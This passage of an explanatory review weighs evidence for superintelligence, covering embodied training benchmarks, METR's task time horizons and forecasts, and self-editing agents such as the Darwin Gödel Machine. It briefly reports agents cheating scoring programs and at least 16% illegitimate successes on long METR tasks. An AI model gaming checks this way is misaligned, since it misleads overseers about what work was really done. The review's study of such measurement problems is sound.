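The proofs also don't show that AI has overcome the abstraction barrier, at least in its strict form. The philosopher Margaret Boden divides creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas and creating a new space. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two groups, because people supplied the concepts and the problems. The boundary between these groups and the third is partly a matter of judgement, since a long proof can require ideas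 that nobody had used before.

### Spatial reasoning in RynnBrain 1.1

Experiments on physical training mostly measure spatial skills. In *RynnBrain 1.1*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) took three versions of Alibaba's general model Qwen3.5 and trained them further on images and videos of physical scenes. The versions had 2 billion, 9 billion and 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The tasks included judging spatial relations, predicting paths and marking where a robot should grip a mug. The table compares the resulting models with the original Qwen3.5 models. Each cell gives the scores of the small, medium and large versions.

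| Test | Task | RynnBrain 1.1 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Judge distances and layout from video | 72.9, 74.9, 75.0 | 44.1, 61.0, 66.6 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Point to a place described in words | 58.5, 67.2, 79.1 | 30.0, 37.3, 69.3 |
| ERQA | Answer varied questions about robot tasks | 42.3, 47.5, 54.3 | 33.0, 41.5, 62.0 |
| MMSI | Combine several images of a scene | 40.5, 47.0, 52.0 | 28.3, 13.4, 9.2 |
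| MindCube | Imagine a scene from another viewpoint | 61.7, 86.9, 89.6 | 37.5, 33.1, 30.8 |

On the first three tests, the Qwen models improved with size even without the extra training, and on ERQA the largest one overtook the RynnBrain model of the same size. On MMSI and MindCube, however, larger Qwen models did worse, and RynnBrain's average lead on these two tests grew from 18.2 points at the smallest size to 50.8 at the largest. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning across viewpoints and over time does not emerge from general scaling and requires explicit embodied training.

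The results support a weaker conclusion. MMSI questions offer four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. The largest Qwen model scored 9.2%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, so the scoring method may explain part of the decline. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's general model, scored 49.2 on MMSI and 70.8 on MindCube. General models can clearly acquire much of this skill, although Google does not publish its training data, which may include similar material. The evidence about time is even weaker, because Qwen improved steadily on the video test.

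RynnBrain learned these skills from data, not by acting. Its training at this stage used images, recordings and written answers that people or other programs had produced. It differed from Qwen3.5 in the subject matter of its data. SenseNova-SI1.5, whose developers had concentrated on spatial intelligence, is similar in size to the medium RynnBrain and scored even higher on MindCube, at 92.1 against 86.9.

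The training did help robots. Li and colleagues gave a RynnBrain model and a Qwen model the same further training in robot control and tested both on three long tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The RynnBrain version succeeded 86.7% of the time and the Qwen version 60%, which supports step 6. Li and colleagues report no tests of mathematics, coding or other reasoning unrelated to space, so the experiment can't support step 7.

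### Agents in simulated worlds

Agents in simulated worlds learn by acting, and training them costs less than training robots. In 2023 DeepMind's Adaptive Agent trained in a simulator that could generate an enormous range of 3D tasks from simple rules. It learned new tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. These tasks came from the same simulator, so the result shows fast adaptation within one family of problems.

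SIMA 2 plays ordinary video games as a human would, by viewing the screen and controlling the keyboard and mouse. DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small general model, and trained it in ten environments, including the space game No Man's Sky. Most of the training data came from recordings of human players. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. In tests in the training environments from starting points it had not seen, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as human players. It was weaker at gathering resources and at combat.

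The harder tests used games that DeepMind had left out of the agent's training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game so new that Gemini's training data probably contained little about it. Another was a set of 50 tasks in Minecraft, which Gemini's training data covered extensively. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent generalized robustly to unseen environments. The agent could also act in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, a learned world model, generated on demand, but DeepMind judged those trials qualitatively and gave no success rate. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion, which could make generated worlds more useful for training.

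Much of what SIMA 2 carried over to new situations came from Gemini. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data was only in English. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that it should look for a red one. In these cases, knowledge from text improved action in a simulated world. Step 7 needs the reverse, but the paper claims only that SIMA 2 retained Gemini's core reasoning. To preserve that reasoning, DeepMind found that it had to mix Gemini's ordinary training data with the gameplay data.

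*EmboMatrix* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model that learned through simulated action. The 7-billion-parameter model beat a strong baseline by 14.2%, but the comparison measured embodied decision-making, the skill the model had practised.

### Effects on other kinds of reasoning

Training for physical tasks can damage a general model. *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model answered 29.2% of questions about driving scenes correctly before it was trained to drive on recorded data, and 11.1% afterwards. A second driving dataset lowered this to 7.0%. When questions of this kind made up about a tenth of the training examples, accuracy rose to 60.2%, mostly because the model had now been trained on that type of question. Its driving also improved slightly.

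Other developers mix in general data to prevent this kind of loss. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) did so to preserve a robot model's ability to reason. *MolmoAct2* (2026) tried four mixtures, with embodied data making up 30% to 90% of the visual training data. An even split gave the best compromise between embodied and general benchmarks. If training on embodied data made models more intelligent in general, a larger share of it should have raised both sets of scores.

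Reasoning can also improve without new sensory data. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), training on text alone raised a model's score for reasoning about sound and video by 9.59 points and lowered its perception score by 0.96.

The closest thing to positive evidence for step 7 comes from training a model on two very simple games. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a general model with 7 billion parameters. In Snake, the model chose the best and worst next moves on a small grid. In the other game, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The training contained no equations or worked solutions, yet the model improved on visual mathematics and on questions from many academic subjects. Its average gain on three visual mathematics benchmarks was larger than that of a model trained on a large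 collection of mathematics problems.

This is real transfer from games to academic questions, but the experiment provides limited evidence about embodiment. Neither game involves a body. The Snake positions came from games that another program had played, so the model's moves never affected the positions it saw next. The instructions also included mathematical hints, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple along the grid, and Xie and colleagues found that such hints contributed to the transfer. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates, and the rotation game helped most with questions about angles and lengths, which matches the content of each game. Practice with well-chosen puzzles could explain all of these results.

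A direct test of step 7 would give three identical copies of one model the same amount of data and computing power. One copy would act in a simulated world, another would learn from recordings of the first copy's actions, and the third would study more text. Researchers would then test all three on problems with no spatial content, such as legal reasoning or algebra. The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein used the same logic in 1963, when they put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements normally by sight. That experiment tested movement rather than general intelligence, and there appears to be no published equivalent that tests AI models on reasoning unrelated to the physical world.

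## Measured trends in what agents can do

Step 1 is the claim that more computing power lets agents do longer and harder tasks. The best-known evidence is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result.

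1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.
2. An agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
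4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR reads off the 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes b about 0.8. The curve then predicts success on about 95% of four-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

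The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. Someone who already knew it would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

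### From minutes to a working week

At the start of 2024, the best agents could do tasks that take people a few minutes. The table shows how the length of tasks agents can do has grown since GPT-4. The first four estimates come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the fifth from METR, and the last from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information.

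| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | not given |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | not given |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours, on a newer set of tasks | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | not given |

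METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Growth has since sped up. In August 2025, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days for models released after 2023, with a range of 104 to 158. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to Faisal.

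In the table, the horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

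The speed-up also doesn't seem to come from easy tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the chart probably overstates progress in the earlier period.

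The latest 50% horizons are more doubtful. Readers discussing *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the faster trend, pointed out that 80% horizons had returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model while 50% horizons kept climbing steeply. When METR (2026) tried other reasonable statistical models, most lowered the recent 50% horizons and often raised the 80% ones. Part of the gap between the two may therefore come from the choice of statistical model.

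### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate the upper limit of an agent's ability only if the agent fails at some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which take people up to about 30 hours, so the interval around its estimate is very wide. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

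Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Long tasks are also harder to score. Metavert mentions a report in which reviewers judged that at least 16% of the successes scored on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate.

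*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks, for which most of the human completion times are estimates, and others that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of them useful, but the ratings improved. METR rated the best designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few judgement tasks to fit a trend to them yet.

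Ordinary benchmarks become less useful in a different way, as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a broad exam from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Lee recounts that GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, after which companies stopped reporting MMLU scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is intended to keep measuring progress after models approach the maximum score on individual tests. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model that scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one shows how much harder the new one is, so harder tests can extend the scale. According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on this index also became about twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that the speed-up is peculiar to METR's tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment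 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the index. However, the index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain can't be converted into hours of work without further assumptions.

### Horizons in other fields

In 2025 METR compared software with other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons themselves differed widely. In mid-2025, horizons on coding, mathematics and science questions were often an hour or more, while those for agents operating a computer through its screen were only about two minutes. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly than the language models, with its horizon doubling roughly every 20 months.

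The comparison included a robotics benchmark, RLBench, in which a simulated arm does short tasks such as opening a drawer. Tasks this short can't be used to measure a long time horizon. Google DeepMind did not give success rates for its recent robot demonstrations, so they can't be placed on the chart.

These levels are more than a year old and will have changed considerably. METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent that can complete week-long software tasks may therefore be unable to complete week-long tasks in a warehouse, or even in an office where most of the work is done in programs written by others.

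### Effective compute

Computing power for AI has grown rapidly over the same period. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. The three trends behind this growth are not equally dependable.

- **Hardware, 1.5 times a year.** Computing power per dollar has grown at about this rate for six decades, which makes it the most dependable of the three.
- **Investment, 2.5 times a year.** Spending on hardware has grown this fast for about a decade. *METR Time Horizons* expects that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.
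- **Algorithms, 3 times a year.** Researchers have tracked how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and found that the amount falls about threefold a year. A newer estimate for modern models is sixfold, which would raise the total to about 22-fold.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined the three in a single graph of the effective compute available to the largest experiments. It found that better algorithms were contributing about as much as better hardware.

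Even if spending stopped growing, existing abilities would become much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that improvements in hardware and algorithms alone cut the computing cost of a given job at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years. This forecast covers only the cost of what AI can already do.

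Time horizons have recently grown about as fast as effective compute, but that is weak evidence that one causes the other. *METR Time Horizons* points out that AI companies' revenue has also been growing about tenfold a year.

### Scaling laws, reinforcement learning and the data wall

Scaling laws are better evidence of cause because researchers derive them by training similar models with different amounts of compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting the next word fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, provided that the model's size and the amount of training text grew accordingly. Such laws are most reliable over a limited range.

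A scaling law for prediction error cannot be used to predict when a model will be able to repair a database or plan an experiment. Genewein and colleagues leave open how useful ability grows with compute. Progress will be steady if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed amount of ability, but exponential if ability grows in proportion to effective compute.

The laws for text also don't explain why horizons started growing faster in 2024, since spending on compute did not start growing faster at the same time. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which works well in coding and mathematics because a verifier can check the answers. Expanding it also took little extra compute at first. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power used in training, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. If it takes half, a tenfold increase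 makes the total 5.5 times as large.

The post therefore predicted that progress would slow down in 2026 or 2027. The phase when gains took little computing power seems to be over, given how much the later stages of training now use. But growth in METR's 50% horizons had not yet slowed in November 2026, when they were doubling every 3.6 months. The episode supports step 1, since more compute for reinforcement learning brought longer horizons, with the qualification that developers first had to find a method that made good use of it.

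The supply of text is another possible limit, which researchers call the data wall. Training efficiently with 100 times as much compute takes roughly ten times as much text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the data wall fairly smoothly by training on data that AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. This is easiest where a verifier can reject wrong answers. Good new data is harder to produce in fields without one, so the data wall could make progress uneven instead of halting it everywhere.

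### Forecasts and their record

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research during 2027, with superintelligence soon after. Its forecasts for 2025 were too fast. One reader in the forum discussion *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August. Another noted that the scenario had models scoring 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. Greenblatt had also thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

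In 2026, by contrast, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made predictions for the year on 14 January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra considered the ones about software engineering much too conservative. In April, Lee extended a trend in which the length of tasks agents can manage doubles every six or seven months, and expected them to manage 40-hour tasks in 2027, but they reached about that level in 2026.

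Forecasts were even further off for tasks that a model has to solve without writing out its reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast that time horizons on these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes.

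The newest forecasts concern automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

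That condition is step 5, and a trend in capabilities can't establish it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to the finding by shifting strongly towards an earlier date for automated AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards, partly because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

Forecasts so far give some reason to trust the direction of the trend but little reason to trust exact dates. Forecasters who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 predicted it too early, and those who then went back to the old trend made predictions that were too late.

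### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear measure of success, while most jobs involve other people, changing goals, and results that colleagues may judge differently. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Public benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that a model may have seen the questions and answers during training. METR keeps many of its tasks private and runs them only with providers that don't retain the data. This protects against memorized answers, but developers can still train heavily on similar programming tasks, and reinforcement learning gives them good reason to.

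Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

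Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold. Some work requests, however short, are impossible or lack information the agent needs. Suppose 15% of requests are like this. The agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, this makes the 80% horizon more than five times shorter. If the share is 19%, the horizon is about 40 times shorter, which is as large as the gap Naam found. If the share is above 20%, there is no 80% horizon, because the agent can't reach 80% overall at any task length.

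Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Impossible requests are a poorer explanation for this slow growth, because a constant share of them would shorten every horizon by about the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Employees may have started giving better models harder work of the same length, but four months of data from one company is too little to tell.

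### From days to years

The table shows how long agents would take to reach much longer tasks if their horizon started at 40 hours and kept doubling at either the recent rate or the older one.

| Task length for one person | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 32 months | 63 months |

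These are 50% horizons, the task lengths at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about five and a half times shorter. If that gap held, reaching the same task lengths at 80% reliability would take about 9 months longer at the faster rate and 17 months longer at the slower one.

The argument for extending the trend line is that it has already held over a very wide range of task lengths. GPT-2 could do tasks that take people about two seconds. A working week is 72,000 times as long, and a working year is only 50 times longer than that. METR also compared different curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

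The argument against the forecast is that year-long projects may need abilities that shorter tasks barely test. People on such projects have to choose their own goals, notice when a plan has stopped making sense and learn things they will use months later. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models. Models also lacked judgement on METR's newest tasks, and choosing what to work on takes a similar kind of judgement. The forecast would also be very hard to check. Timing one programmer on a 2,000-hour task would cost METR at least $100,000 and take about a year, by which time the model under test would be obsolete.

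Even a ten-year horizon would match the work of only one person, while Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence refers to tens of thousands of experts. METR doesn't count work as one long task if people can easily split it up, so adding up hours can't extend the chart to that standard.

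## Experiments with agents that learn and rewrite themselves

Time horizons have grown mostly because people trained better models. According to steps 2 and 3, agents can produce some of the improvement themselves, by learning from experience after training or by improving their own code or training. Researchers can test both claims by letting an agent change one part of itself while the rest stays fixed.

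### The parts an agent can change

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divide an agent into its model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools and its architecture, which determines the order in which the parts run. They write self-evolution as a function:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′

Here Π is the whole agent, τ is the record of what it did on a task, r is the feedback it received, and Π′ is the changed agent that takes on the next task. A change counts only if it comes from the agent's own experience and still affects its behaviour later. The agent must also start some of the learning itself. Gao and colleagues describe self-evolution without human help as an aspiration, not the current norm.

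The experiments in this section change one or more of four things:

- **Notes** are cheap and easy to correct, but they take up room in the context window.
- **The scaffold** is code, so a coding agent can edit it like any other program.
- **Training data** that an agent produces can improve the next version of its model.
- **Weights**, the numbers inside the model, can hold a skill without filling the context window. Changing them for one task can damage other abilities that depend on the same numbers.

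### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change would be useful. In practice nobody can prove in advance that a new search tool, for example, will help a language model, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

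The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which creates a new agent.
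4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it passes that stage. On the SWE-bench benchmark, the best agents attempt a further 140.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine offspring, the two are about equally likely. Weak agents thus keep some chance of leading to a later breakthrough.

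After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the edits were practical. The agent gained tools to view selected lines and replace specific text, and it began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

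Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a 50-task subset, on which the original agent scored 14.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

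The third row matters most for self-improvement because its editor never got better. Scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, more than half of the full system's gains. The remaining 11 and 10 points suggest that agents that were better at coding also made better edits. They also broke themselves less often. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing.

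The subset scores are somewhat inflated because the system chose its best agent by performance on those same tasks. The gain was 24 points on the subset but 16.5 on the full Polyglot benchmark. The result was otherwise stable, as three runs on the subset averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### The limits of a frozen model

The model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine never changed, so the system could only find better ways to use abilities the model already had. The system also started from a deliberately basic scaffold, and some of its discoveries were features human engineers already gave their agents.

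Some of the edits also helped a different model. When the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, but in their Polyglot tests, the scaffold evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only a little over one point each.

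*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) states the limit formally. If V is the current score, the maximum is 1 and η is the gain from each edit, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V

If performance has a fixed ceiling, the gains from each edit must shrink towards zero as edits continue indefinitely. A growing scaffold can escape this limit only if its gains stay above some fixed minimum, which requires it to keep making new kinds of task possible. A model that already does well without help leaves less for any scaffold to improve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SICA, an earlier self-editing agent, ran into this kind of saturation.

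### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents by how well each one's clade performs, meaning all the agents descended from it (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). An agent with an ordinary score can still be a good parent if its descendants do well.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) based each edit to an agent on better evidence. Their editor can compare an agent's runs on different tasks, or two agents' runs on the same task, so it is less likely to treat a one-off failure as a general weakness. Their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine were given the same frozen Qwen model, 24 edits and 200 test runs. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Mendel system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley system reached 77.9%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel system raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, a gain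 of six tasks.

The scaffold evolved on Polyglot also raised the score on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley system's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%. These results are good evidence that some edits give an agent a way of working that it can reuse on other tasks, although cost limited the number of independent runs Liu and colleagues could make.

In these systems, people wrote the procedure that produces new agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put most of that procedure in code the agent can edit, then tested whether a system could get better at improving itself.

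The researchers first let the agent improve itself for 100 rounds at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting editor to an unrelated task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped it from changing itself further. Within 50 rounds it produced a grader with 63% accuracy. In the same number of rounds, the original editor typically produced a grader that scored zero because it could not give its answers in the required format. The researchers kept nearly all of the benefit when they moved only the editing part of the code, but very little when they moved only the part that does the tasks.

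This is evidence that a system can become better at improving agents. But when the editors could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, the experienced one reached 64% and the original one 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience saved time at the start but did not clearly raise the final level. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, which step 5 requires.

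### Better scaffolds or more attempts

An agent usually succeeds more often when it gets more attempts at a task, even if its scaffold never improves. Self-editing loops use many attempts during development, and the agents they produce may also make more attempts at each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with simple repetition at equal budgets, using 89 command-line tasks, three models and five rounds or attempts per method. The table shows average success rates.

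| Method | No test results available | Test results available, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Attempts that each revise the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Simple repetition did better in both settings. When test results were available, a single attempt with the evolved scaffold succeeded 69.7% of the time, only about two points more than with the original scaffold. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) similarly finds that overfitting and extra attempts explain a large share of the gains in many settings.

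These results do not invalidate the control experiments in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because Wang and colleagues used a different editing method, began with a well-engineered scaffold that left less room for improvement, and stopped after five rounds. They also found that editing helps in long games with unfamiliar rules, where revising the scaffold beat repeated attempts by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. Such games give frequent feedback, and what an agent learns early about the rules remains useful for the rest of the game.

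Better safeguards can also help the gains carry over to new tasks. *RRSI* (2026) limits which edits a system can propose and which it keeps. Its scaffolds did better on unseen tasks and cost less to run than scaffolds evolved without these limits.

### Changing the scaffold and the weights together

Experiments are easier to run when the agent's model is frozen, but *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed the model to change. It gave five leading models the task of improving a much weaker agent by editing its scaffold, training its model or both. Each had 24 hours, four processors and $100 to spend on examples from a stronger "teacher" model.

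The weak agent's average score across five benchmarks rose from 1.1% to 31.2% when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the work, and to 24.2% when Claude Opus 5 did. For comparison, a version that the model's developer trained to follow instructions scored 37.4% with a reference scaffold.

In the 53 systems that passed the integrity checks, better scaffolds added 15.7 points on average and training added 4.9. Training worked poorly on long coding tasks. Every model Astra trained for them did worse than the untrained one, so Astra submitted the untrained model each time. None of the five leading models tried reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to improve coding.

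Scaffolds and weights were also hard to improve separately. The trained models averaged 19.8% with the scaffolds built for them and 2.6% with the reference scaffold, because they had learned behavior suited to one set of tools. In one run, a round of training helped until Astra revised the scaffold. The same weights then did worse than the untrained model, and Astra had to train again with fresh examples.

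The weak agent never took over the work of improving itself, so these experiments measure how well a strong model can improve a weak one. They show that agents can carry out step 3 across both parts of a system, at least for small models, but they cannot show whether progress would speed up if each improved agent built the next.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's computing costs

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and others at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is the clearest case of an AI system's output feeding back into AI production. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. AlphaEvolve selects earlier versions from a database and prompts Google's Gemini models to generate changes. It then runs and scores each new version and stores the promising ones for later rounds.

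One of its programs improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another made one of Gemini's training routines 23% faster and cut the model's total training time by 1%. Genewein and colleagues also mention improvements to chip circuits that went into production.

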